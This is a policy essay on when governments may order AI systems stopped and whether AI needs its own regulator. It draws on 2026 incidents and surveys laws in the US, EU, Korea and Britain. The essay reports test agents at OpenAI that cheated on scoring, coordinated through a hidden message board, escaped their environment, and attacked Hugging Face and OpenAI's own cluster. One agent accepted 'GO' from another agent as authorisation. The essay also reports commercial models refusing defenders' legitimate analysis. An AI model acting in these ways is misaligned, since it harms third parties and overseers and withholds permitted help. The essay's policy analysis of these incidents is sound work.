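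Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published when the dispute ended, acknowledges that in one case the Amazon researchers also got the model to write code showing how to exploit a weakness. Every other model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including its much less capable Haiku 4.5. If those results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 kept very little from attackers. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and a bypass that produces something harmless is still some reason to fear another that produces something harmful. On the risk of other bypasses, Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

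The government's history with Anthropic made the order look more like a punishment. The Pentagon had already blacklisted the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new restriction. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills. This does not prove that the order was a punishment, but without published reasons, outsiders had no good way to rule it out.

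The withdrawal affected more people than the order named. By Anthropic's account, hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. The organisations using Mythos 5 lost a defensive tool, and Rozenshtein points out that barring foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

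Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. On 30 June it lifted the export controls, and on 1 July Fable 5 became available again worldwide, nineteen days after the order. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

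### The attack on Hugging Face

A week later, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, about 1,200 of them found one another on an improvised message board, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

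The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of them had already got the right answer by cheating. They kept going because they believed the scoring also checked how they had found it. The scoring did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

The attack ran from 9 to 13 July, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses AI to separate serious warnings from routine ones, detected the intrusion. Its staff closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and informed the police. On 16 July, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company had found no tampering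 with the public models on its site. It still did not know whose model was behind the attack.

Hugging Face had removed the agents from its own systems, but they were still running at OpenAI. Between 13 and 19 July, they targeted OpenAI's internal networks and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to start halting the tests. The next day, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended a week earlier.

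OpenAI had missed earlier chances. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed an internal software service. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which accidentally wiped the message board. OpenAI then restarted the tests. The leaders handling the crash did not know about the board or understand its importance. By 8 July, the agents had built a new message board.

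Outsiders have checked only part of this account. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's premises. It covers events from 26 June to 13 July, but not the first warnings in May or the week when the agents attacked OpenAI itself.

### Perez's four questions, applied to both

The Commerce Department used a power designed for exports, and it was unclear whether that power extended to an online service. The government could also hold back a model without an order. Perez notes that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 that summer at the government's request, voluntarily but under protest.

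Hugging Face could shut the intruder out of its own machines but had no control over the machines the agents came from. OpenAI did, and had shown it would use that control. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused another unreleased model after the model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. In the Hugging Face case, the people who could have stopped the tests did not know they needed to. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not switched them on for these tests. In Perez's terms, a stop was available but not used, which is a different failure from lacking the law or technology to stop a system.

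The agents were also confused about who could authorise their actions. One recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, and paused. Another then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission and carried on. Requiring approval does not restrain an agent that will accept it from anyone.

Hugging Face had the clearest evidence because it could see an intruder in its systems. In June there was no agreed measure of how serious a bypass had to be before a government should act. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass by how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A shared scale would have given both sides something specific to argue about. But Anthropic is drafting this one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and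 other partners, several of which sell AI models, so governments would be unwise to adopt it without testing it themselves.

It was harder to settle whose knowledge should count. Anthropic had the best information about Fable 5 but also the strongest commercial reason to keep it available. Officials disclosed too little of their evidence for others to judge it, and no independent body decided between the company and the officials. In July the knowledge was split between Hugging Face, which had a record of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions but did not know the source, and OpenAI, which had the source but had not noticed the attack.

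Both stops were imprecise in some respects. The June order concerned foreigners but also removed the models from Americans. The classifier that replaced it targeted one technique but took more than two weeks to arrive. Hugging Face's measures mainly affected its own systems, but when its investigators asked other companies' commercial models to analyse the attack, the models refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines. Nobody has shown that the classifier added after the June order caused any of these refusals, but refusals like these are a drawback of such caution.

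Anthropic's models came back after the government had tested a specific repair, first for trusted organisations and later for the public, although nobody had published the conditions beforehand. OpenAI, by contrast, restarted its tests in July after repairing the damage it could see, without finding out what the agents had been doing. It later responded much more strictly, locking away the model mainly responsible, pausing some training, and starting to write clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models would behave, and OpenAI itself would decide when it had enough.

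## When may a government order an AI system to be stopped?

The US government turned to export controls when it wanted two of Anthropic's models withdrawn in June 2026, because Congress has never given officials a general power to stop an AI system. Several other countries have laws on stopping AI, but each covers only part of what is needed. Some rules require a company to build a way to stop its system. Others require the company or its customer to stop the system in certain circumstances, or let a public authority order a halt. Such an order has no effect if nobody has built a way to carry it out, and a stop mechanism is of little use if the only people allowed to use it profit from keeping the system running.

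### The laws of Europe and Korea

The EU AI Act contains all three kinds of rule, but they fit together badly. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to make it stoppable. This duty covers only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers. The invoice agent would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 14 would not require its developer to give it a halt button.

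Article 26(5) sometimes requires an organisation to suspend its use of a high-risk system. Suppose a bank follows the instructions for its credit-scoring system but has reason to think the system still presents a risk to people's rights. The bank must stop using it and inform the provider and the national authority, though other banks can carry on using the system. Perez adds that the provider writes those instructions, and that the article gives the bank no independent way to find the risks.

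Neither duty applies yet. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems this summer. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

National authorities have had their powers under Articles 79 to 82 since 2 August 2026, sixteen months before the first of those duties begins. Under Article 79, an authority that finds a system in breach of the Act must tell the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it, and must act itself if the operator does not. Article 80 lets the authority challenge a provider's claim that its system is not high-risk. Article 81 extends a justified national measure to every member state, and Article 82 covers a high-risk system that complies with the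 Act but is still dangerous.

These powers mainly concern whether a system may be on the market. An authority can reach a running system indirectly by ordering a recall, which the Act defines to include disabling a system that customers already have. But as Perez points out, no authority can order anyone to use the stop that Article 14 requires. The procedure can also be slow. The authority can set a shorter deadline, but an operator may get up to 15 working days to comply, whereas the attack on Hugging Face was over in four days.

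The Act treats general-purpose models separately. Article 93 lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall one. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Korean government agencies can order an emergency shutdown, but companies have no duty to build a way to carry one out. Under a 2020 law on digital services, the head of any central government agency can require a shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". Whoever receives the request must comply unless they have good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency could order a company to use one that does not exist. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole government, with no body responsible for it, would work in an emergency.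 Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a breach of its safety duties, but only after an investigation. It also funds research into how an emergency shutdown might work.

### Seven instruments out of forty

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards, international codes and company policies on AI, and found binding rules on stopping in only seven.

| Law | Duty to build a stop | Duty to use it | Public power to order a halt |
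|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems | Yes, for organisations using those systems | Withdrawal or recall from the market |
| Korea, digital services law | No, only a recommendation | Yes, when an agency requires it | Yes, for imminent harm to life or body |
| Korea, AI law | No | No | Only to end a breach, after an investigation |
| Vietnam, AI law | No | Yes, after a serious incident | Yes, when necessary |
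| China, generative AI rules (2023) | No | Yes, to stop producing illegal content | Yes, if the provider refuses to correct a breach or the case is serious |
| China, rules on human-like AI (2026) | No | Yes, on finding a major security threat | Yes, for the service |
| California, AI labelling law | No | Yes, by revoking the licence of a customer who disables the labels | Only by going to court |

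The figure of seven in forty understates how far the law provides for stopping AI systems. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, which all address much the same problem, and another twelve are technical standards, voluntary codes and company policies. Of the remaining fifteen, seven contain a binding stop provision. Perez also left out laws on particular activities, such as vehicle codes, some of which let officials take a dangerous self-driving car off the road.

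The content of the seven laws is a better reason for concern. Only the EU's law, Vietnam's and the older Korean one provide a way to stop a running system. The other four apply to a service, a licence or a breach. None of the seven sets out how several companies should coordinate a halt, what they must preserve and when the system may run again, and none covers the servers an agent runs on, the chips or the power supply. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, comes closest to fully dividing responsibilities, because the company must act after a serious incident and the authority can step in whether or not the company does.

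### American law and the bills to change it

In early June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14,409, which asks officials to design a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The section on this scheme expressly does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order does not prevent Congress from creating such a requirement for new models, and it does not address who could halt a model already in use.

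Other American authorities can stop some AI under general law once they have established a violation. Perez describes how the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, made the photo company Everalbum delete models it had trained on users' faces without proper consent. The commission also barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. Such orders do stop AI systems, but slowly. Everalbum had ninety days to comply, and in both cases the main proof of deletion was the company's own sworn statement.

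The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Secretary of Homeland Security an emergency power. It would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Secretary could order a halt after any of four kinds of incident:

- someone or something sabotages a lawful shutdown;
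- the system behaves in a way its developer did not intend and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage;
- the system conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or a shutdown mechanism;
- people lose control of the system, for example because it pursues a goal nobody gave it.

A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

This power probably would not have covered either of the stops of 2026. Bypassing a model's safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5, does not count as any of the four incidents unless serious harm follows. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that the bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company has not offered to others. The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The U.S.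 House of Representatives' text exempts red-teaming, which it defines as taking place "in a controlled environment", and "other structured testing", which it does not define. A lawyer could argue that the attack was not red-teaming because the agents had left the controlled environment, but it might still count as other structured testing.

The revenue test creates another gap. Read literally, it would exempt a new model, which earned nothing in the previous year, during the months when people understand it least. The Secretary could close the gap when updating the definitions, which the bill would require within 90 days of becoming law and every year afterwards.

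At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when it would otherwise lapse. Lieu could then reintroduce it from a stronger position, because House Democrats will hold the majority and have elected him to their fourth-highest post.

Feldgoise and colleagues list Senate bill 5417 and a House bill from Representative Kean among the recent kill-switch bills. The Senate blocked the AI Emergency Button Act in September, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Republican John Kennedy, had asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse, so the result shows little about how a majority would vote.

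California is at an earlier stage. Its governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order on 18 September to advance the creation of a kill switch. Chen (2026), in *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models*, reports that the order calls for an expert panel to develop safety measures, so it starts the design work but does not yet create a power to order a shutdown. Two years earlier, Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down a large model, its training and every derivative under their control. California already requires companies to report critical safety incidents, as New York will from January, but neither state's law lets the office that receives the report stop the model.

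### Britain's refusal

Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported on 7 September that members of the House of Lords had asked the British government for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI. The government refused that Friday. The Cabinet Office responded to the idea of a last-resort power by saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*).

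That is largely true of the models themselves. Smith (2026) notes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models. A British minister could not go to the data centre and have the model shut down.

Britain can control who uses a model inside the country, though, and the government was already seeking powers to do that. In August it proposed amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a senior minister order energy, water, transport and health organisations to stop using a supplier's products, or to disable equipment they have already installed. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) describes the proposal as an adaptation of the powers Britain used against Huawei equipment in its 5G networks. The amendments apply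 to technology suppliers in general, but they seem broad enough to let a minister order a hospital to stop using a particular AI model.

A further amendment, of 19 October, deals with AI directly. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that it is meant to help the government find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that detailed regulations and a consultation will follow. According to Smith, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models, and impose sanctions on those that refused. Ministers could use these powers to gather evidence for stopping an AI system, but not to order the stop. Smith objects that the government introduced the clause so late that Monday 26 October was probably Parliament's only real chance to examine it.

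### The case for a power

The most obvious argument for an emergency power is speed, because a court case or a market recall takes weeks and an agent can do serious damage in an afternoon. But a government can't respond to an incident until it learns of it, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Even if the bill had applied, the report would not have been due until 4 August, about three weeks after the attack ended. California's law is better in this respect because it requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

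The other main argument is that companies have commercial reasons to keep their systems running. Most existing rules nevertheless let companies decide whether to stop. Even the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, under which developers promise not to offer a model with unacceptable risks, lets each developer decide which risks are acceptable.

Companies sometimes pause or reverse their own work on a model. In August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached a critical level of hacking skill, and it paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Earlier in the year Anthropic undid part of a model's training after finding that the model was exploiting flaws in its tasks to earn reward. But Anthropic did not disclose this until August, and outsiders cannot judge whether a company stops often enough if they learn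 of its decisions only months later.

Perez's study of incidents supports a government power to order halts more strongly for some harms than for others. In incidents involving AI agents, people usually lacked the technology to stop the system rather than the authority, so this power would do little about such incidents unless the law also required companies to build that technology.

### The case against

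A government could use a stop power to punish a company or silence a service it dislikes. According to Perez, China's rules, including their stop provisions, serve mainly to control information. The British amendments of August would let ministers act against a supplier without naming it in public or sending it a copy of the order, and could forbid the company that receives the order from discussing it. A supplier would find it hard to challenge an order it had never seen. The worry extends beyond secret powers, since the US government never published its June order or the legal basis for it.

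An order given in good faith can still do more harm than the danger it is meant to prevent. If hospitals rely on a model to schedule operations, suddenly withdrawing it could injure patients. S.B. 1047 and the federal AI Kill Switch Act would both require someone to consider the risk that a shutdown poses to critical infrastructure. Under the federal bill, though, that duty applies when the Secretary writes the general rules. An emergency order need only be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, a test that does not expressly include the harm the order itself might do.

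Many models are also beyond the reach of a government's orders. An order to an American developer does not affect a Chinese open-weight model on a private machine in Brazil. Even when courts can reach a company, they have disagreed about whether their orders should apply worldwide. Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order that made Google remove search results worldwide, while the EU's highest court declined to require worldwide removal in a privacy case. Stopping only the companies within reach may also push users towards models that nobody can shut down.

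*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) objects that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when. This is a fair criticism of the current bills, but it is also a reason to define the power more carefully. The events of June suggest that a government without a suitable power will look for an unsuitable one with fewer limits. The risk of abuse and the collateral harm are therefore better arguments for a tightly limited power than for none. But no drafting can solve the problem of reach, so a stop order can often only give the government more time, and a country like Britain should aim its orders at the hospitals, cloud companies and networks within its borders.

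### What a bounded order would specify

Perez proposes an emergency power with several limits. By comparison, the AI Kill Switch Act leaves much open. The entries on compensation and on a fixed date for the court go beyond Perez's proposal.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | A bounded order |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident that has already occurred | Serious and imminent harm, with written reasons |
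| Means | "Proportionate" action, up to a full shutdown | The least disruptive action that would work |
| Who must act | The company that offers the model | Also cloud hosts and the services that connect agents to their tools |
| Time limit | None | A short period, renewable on fresh evidence |
| Review | A petition to the Secretary, then a federal appeals court | A court decision by a fixed date |
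| Compensation | None | For bystanders, and for the company if the order was unreasonable |
| Restart | No conditions | Conditions in the order, and a named person or body to certify them |
| If the stop fails | An audit of whether the company complied | Further orders in reserve, and services that can run without the model |

A government that must wait for ten deaths before stopping an AI system will act too late, but a power to prevent "imminent harm" depends on a forecast, which officials can exaggerate. The law could require different procedures depending on the evidence. An official should be able to order an immediate halt if an agent is visibly attacking a company's network. If the only evidence is a test suggesting that a model could help an attacker, there is usually time to show the company the result and hear its answer first.

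The least disruptive measure may not be ready when officials need it. In June, for example, the classifier that later replaced the withdrawal was not ready. An order should therefore require the narrowest action available that day, and be replaced with a narrower one as soon as one works. Recipients should also be able to verify quickly that the order is authentic.

A time limit makes officials justify a stop again while the evidence is fresh. If each order lasted seven days, the government would have had to renew its order twice during the nineteen-day withdrawal of Fable 5. But a dangerous system could start again because an official missed a renewal deadline. One solution is to let officials impose a short order alone and require a judge's approval for a longer one, which would last until the company met the restart conditions.

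Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The order would stay in force throughout, which is sensible in a real emergency. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. For a small company that depends on one product, a correct judgment six months later might be useless. If the evidence is secret, a judge could examine it privately, which would still be a better check than giving the company verbal evidence, as Anthropic says happened in its case.

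Even a well-chosen threshold for stopping an AI system produces many false alarms. If the government had to compensate the company for every stop that turned out to be unnecessary, officials would hesitate when they should act. The government could instead pay the company only if the order was unreasonable on the evidence available at the time. Customers who had nothing to do with the danger have a stronger claim than the company. A fund could cover part of their losses, perhaps with contributions from the developers of the largest models. It would also give officials a figure for the collateral harm of each order.

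Restart conditions should be specific enough for the company to know what work to do. For example, the order could require the model to block the reported technique in 99% of tests, using a set of tests that the company has not seen. Both sides could check that, whereas "show that the model is safe" is too vague to meet or enforce. Passing those tests would not rule out a different bypass, so the order might also require a period of limited access before the model returned to the public. The bill already helps with this stage by requiring a company under an order to preserve the model's weights and operating records.

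The order also needs a next step in case the stop fails. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company must confirm that it has complied and the Secretary must verify this, but an audit may come too late if agents are still running on someone else's servers. The first order could give the company an hour to confirm. If it did not, prepared orders would go to the cloud hosts and networks involved. Perez argues that an interruption plan should bind all these companies before an agent goes into use.

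There may be no way to stop a copy on a private machine, in which case the remaining defence is to limit the damage it can do. Hospitals, banks and power companies would need to change stolen credentials, repair the weaknesses the copy exploits and keep running without AI if necessary. The invoice agent's owner needs a smaller version of this plan, in case a government withdraws the model behind the agent on a Friday evening.

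## Why would AI need a regulator of its own?

Even a carefully limited stop order has to come from somebody. A minister, a court or an existing regulator could issue it, so anyone who wants a new public body for AI has to explain why none of them would do. The usual argument makes four claims:

- Some dangers arise in a general-purpose model or agent before any one industry uses it.
- Existing bodies lack the powers and the technical staff to deal with those dangers.
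- Whoever runs gates and stops needs continuous access to evidence, has to act within hours, and must already know whom to call.
- The decision should be independent of both developers and ministers.

The case for a specialist regulator depends on all four premises. If the dangers arose only when AI is used, the regulators of medicine, finance and transport could handle them. If those regulators had the necessary powers and staff, or could easily get them, a new body would be unnecessary. If emergencies could wait, a court would be enough. If independence did not matter, a ministry could do the job.

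### Ten years of proposals

In a 2016 article, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the American lawyer Matthew Scherer proposed a specialist agency that would certify AI systems as safe but could not ban uncertified ones. Companies would have had a reason to be careful, because the maker of a certified system would have limited liability for harm, while the maker of an uncertified one would have to pay even if it had not been careless. A year later, Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* went further and proposed an authorisation chokepoint. An agency would have to approve certain kinds of algorithm before anyone could sell them, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with new medicines.

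Governments mostly preferred to use existing regulators. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how Britain proposed a new regulator for online harms in 2019, then gave the job to Ofcom, which already regulated communications. In its 2021 AI strategy, Britain continued to rely on existing regulators, although it admitted that separate regulators might overlap or contradict one another.

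After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the debate moved from particular uses of AI to the models themselves. An open letter of March 2023, best known for demanding a six-month pause in training, also called for new authorities dedicated to AI. In the United States, Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency* argued that separate rules for each sector did not add up to a national policy. In 2024, Labour promised British voters binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but Britain still has no such law.

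### Danger before anyone uses the model

OpenAI was still testing its agents when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. No hospital, bank or school was using them, so no sector regulator was supervising them. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the minister for AI to ask which reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

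Developers can also make a dangerous model safer in ways their customers can't. Ritchie and colleagues point out that a developer can change the training data or teach the model to refuse harmful requests, and usually knows more about what the model can do. More speculatively, they add that if most industries come to rely on the same few models, one flaw could affect all of them at once. Governments regulate the largest banks directly for much the same reason.

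When asked about giving the AI Security Institute legal powers, however, a British government minister said that existing expert regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems, at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That is right for a great deal of AI. A financial regulator knows far more than an AI engineer about how an unfair loan decision harms a borrower, and a medicines regulator knows what a wrong dose does.

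But "most" allows for exceptions, and governments often regulate both the making of a product and its use. Drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe enough to sell, and doctors still have to prescribe it properly. Aircraft makers, airlines and pilots each have their own duties. Some uses also fall outside every sector. For example, no industry regulator supervises a conversation in which someone at home asks a model for help with making a virus more dangerous.

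The claim therefore holds for a limited set of dangers, mainly hacking, weapons and loss of control. It is much weaker for discrimination, which happens when an employer or lender uses a system on people. Ritchie and colleagues support a regulator for frontier developers, but they would address discrimination by updating existing equality law rather than writing separate rules for AI.

### Powers and people

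In November 2026 MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. These include the lack of a legal right to examine models, of compulsory incident reporting, and of a power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) says that the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing body, "is not a regulator" and relies on companies' cooperation. That cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model before its release, or that a company will act when AISI thinks the model is more dangerous than the company does.

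Other British regulators share the rest of the work. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 have some responsibility for AI, but none has it as its main job. At a parliamentary hearing in February, some of them asked for more money and closer cooperation. The budget of one, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, has been frozen for over a decade (Holmes, 2026). The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, had already found in 2022 that regulators lacked expertise, money and coordination.

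Parliament could fix much of this without creating a new regulator. It gave Ofcom new powers over online safety, and the data protection regulator is gaining the power to compel technical audits. Four of the regulators have coordinated their work through a joint forum since 2020. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), one peer wanted a short law that would give existing regulators a duty to apply common principles. The peer wanted it soon, to avoid the years of argument that surrounded the Online Safety Act.

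That would probably work well for hiring tools and credit scores, but it would be a wasteful way to supervise frontier models because every regulator would need to understand the same few systems. If it took 20 specialists to examine a frontier model properly, 13 regulators with separate teams would need 260. These figures are made up, but specialists who can do this work are scarce and AI companies pay them very well.

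The shortage of staff is a stronger reason to concentrate expertise in one shared team than to found a new organisation, because the team could sit inside an existing regulator. But frontier safety would then compete for attention with that regulator's main work, such as broadcasting or data protection.

A new regulator would also compete for staff, most obviously with AISI. Ritchie and colleagues quote Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who would have expected a government testing body to go "extraordinarily wrong" but found that AISI moved as quickly as a start-up. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, would avoid this competition by turning AISI into the regulator. Ritchie and colleagues lean towards keeping AISI separate, as a source of expertise for an independent regulator, because some experts fear that companies would cooperate less with a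 body that could punish them.

Both arrangements have problems. Even if the two bodies were separate, companies would soon treat AISI's staff as inspectors if the regulator used its legal powers to demand access and then sent those staff in to do the tests. While companies cooperate willingly, a small regulator that relies on AISI for advice seems better, because it puts less of a working institution at risk. If companies stopped cooperating, keeping the two bodies apart would protect little.

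### Someone who can act the same day

In July, Hugging Face and OpenAI each had part of the evidence about the attack. A regulator that received incident reports from every developer might have combined this evidence sooner. But it would have depended on OpenAI to report the early signs, and the OpenAI staff handling them did not realise how important they were.

An American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would station independent examiners inside AI companies, as the US government already does at large banks and nuclear plants. The Pentagon also places staff in its contractors' factories to watch weapons being made. An examiner who worked at OpenAI every day would know which team was running a test and who could halt it, and would not have to wait for the company to decide that something was worth reporting.

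Familiarity with a model would also help officials choose something milder than a shutdown. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) uses the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models to argue for such intermediate options. Officials who had spent months testing the models' safeguards would have been better able to judge how serious the bypass was, and might have had a narrower remedy ready.

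Courts could not easily do this work. They are better suited to reviewing an order than to identifying when one is needed. In *AI and the Public Sector*, a report for the campaign group Open Rights Group, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) points out that British courts are already under strain, that judges may not be well equipped to assess technical evidence, and that courts cannot address systemic problems.

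A ministry is a more serious candidate. In October the British government sought powers to inspect and test AI companies, which, as Smith describes them, would belong to the government and not to a new regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* notes that ministers could hold powers while standards and scientific understanding develop, although a regulator for frontier AI "may eventually be needed". A ministry can hire specialists, keep staff on duty at weekends and maintain a list of telephone numbers as well as a regulator can. The need for access and speed is therefore a good argument for a permanent expert office, but not for placing it outside government.

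A new body would not necessarily be quick either. In September the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed an AI Regulatory Commission, preferably with five members because a group deliberates more and brings in more perspectives. He suggests it might also have to consult the secretaries of defence and state in some cases (Sunstein, 2026, *The AI Regulatory Commission*). That process would suit decisions about licensing models, which can take weeks. In an emergency, one official would need the power to order a short halt, which the commission could then confirm or cancel.

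### Independent of whom?

Developers lose money when their systems stop, so few people would leave shutdown decisions entirely to them. Ministers have conflicts of interest too. The British government has promised rapid economic growth and expects AI to help deliver it, which Ritchie and colleagues see as a reason for ministers to prefer lighter rules. The government is also a large customer. Mackenzie-Gray Scott reports more than 1,500 public contracts for AI, worth £3.35 billion. A minister who has just moved a benefits service onto a company's model would find it awkward to order that model withdrawn.

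Ministers can also be too willing to stop a system. The June order, for example, looked like a punishment of Anthropic. An independent regulator could have reached the same decision, but fewer people would have suspected its motives.

Legal independence does not always hold in practice. In January 2025 the British government replaced the head of the Competition and Markets Authority, which is legally independent, because it thought the authority's plans to promote growth were inadequate. People also move between government and industry. In her letter, Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford, formerly the prime minister's adviser on AI, was taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic while planning to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. She called this "a clear conflict of interest".

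The problem is worse in the United States, where it stems from constitutional law. According to Sunstein, the Supreme Court recently rejected the idea of independent agencies, except for the Federal Reserve and possibly a few others. Congress therefore probably could not stop a president from dismissing the commissioners. A president could publicly promise not to, but nobody could enforce the promise. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under White House control.

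Money is another way to influence a regulator. In *A Research Agenda to Inform Policy Design for a New Digital Regulator*, Lenhart and Ramzanali (2026) ask whether a new American agency could avoid relying on annual budgets from Congress. The FDA collects fees from the companies it regulates, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws money from the Federal Reserve. Fees would protect an AI regulator from a hostile budget vote but make it depend on the companies whose models it might have to stop. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so losing one could noticeably reduce the regulator's income.

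Even imperfect independence has some value. If commissioners serve fixed terms and publish their reasons, a minister who wants to interfere has to do so openly and suffer some political damage. How much independence adds depends on the country. The British Parliament can create a body that ministers may not instruct, so a regulator there would have a real advantage over a ministry. In the United States, the president could probably control either one, so the advantage of a new agency would lie mainly in its expertise and its focus on a single job.

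### Frontier models or all AI?

The four claims fit frontier developers much better than AI in general. Examiners can work permanently at half a dozen companies, but not at every firm that uses an AI agent to pay invoices. Dangers that arise before a model is put to any use come mostly from the most capable general-purpose models. For an ordinary hiring tool or medical scanner, the people who best understand the harm already work for a regulator. A general AI regulator would have to either learn every industry or overrule people who know the industry better.

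In Perez's study of incidents, when harmful systems kept running, people lacked the authority to stop them far more often with ordinary AI, such as the program that scores defendants, than with agents. That is a reason to give somebody authority over ordinary systems, but not necessarily a new body, because the job mostly requires knowledge of courts, lending or employment. With agents, people more often lacked the technology to stop them. A frontier regulator could help by refusing to let a developer release an agent without a working way to stop it.

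Coordination is a better argument for a body with a wide scope. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concludes that many British regulators deal with some AI harms but none coordinates the work, so some people who are harmed cannot get redress. The committee of MPs and peers also found that large developers can too easily pass liability on to the smaller organisations that use their systems. It wants a new regulator, which would cover the entire AI supply chain, according to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026). But Parliament could change who is liable without creating a regulator, and a coordinator needs far fewer staff and powers than a body that supervises everything.

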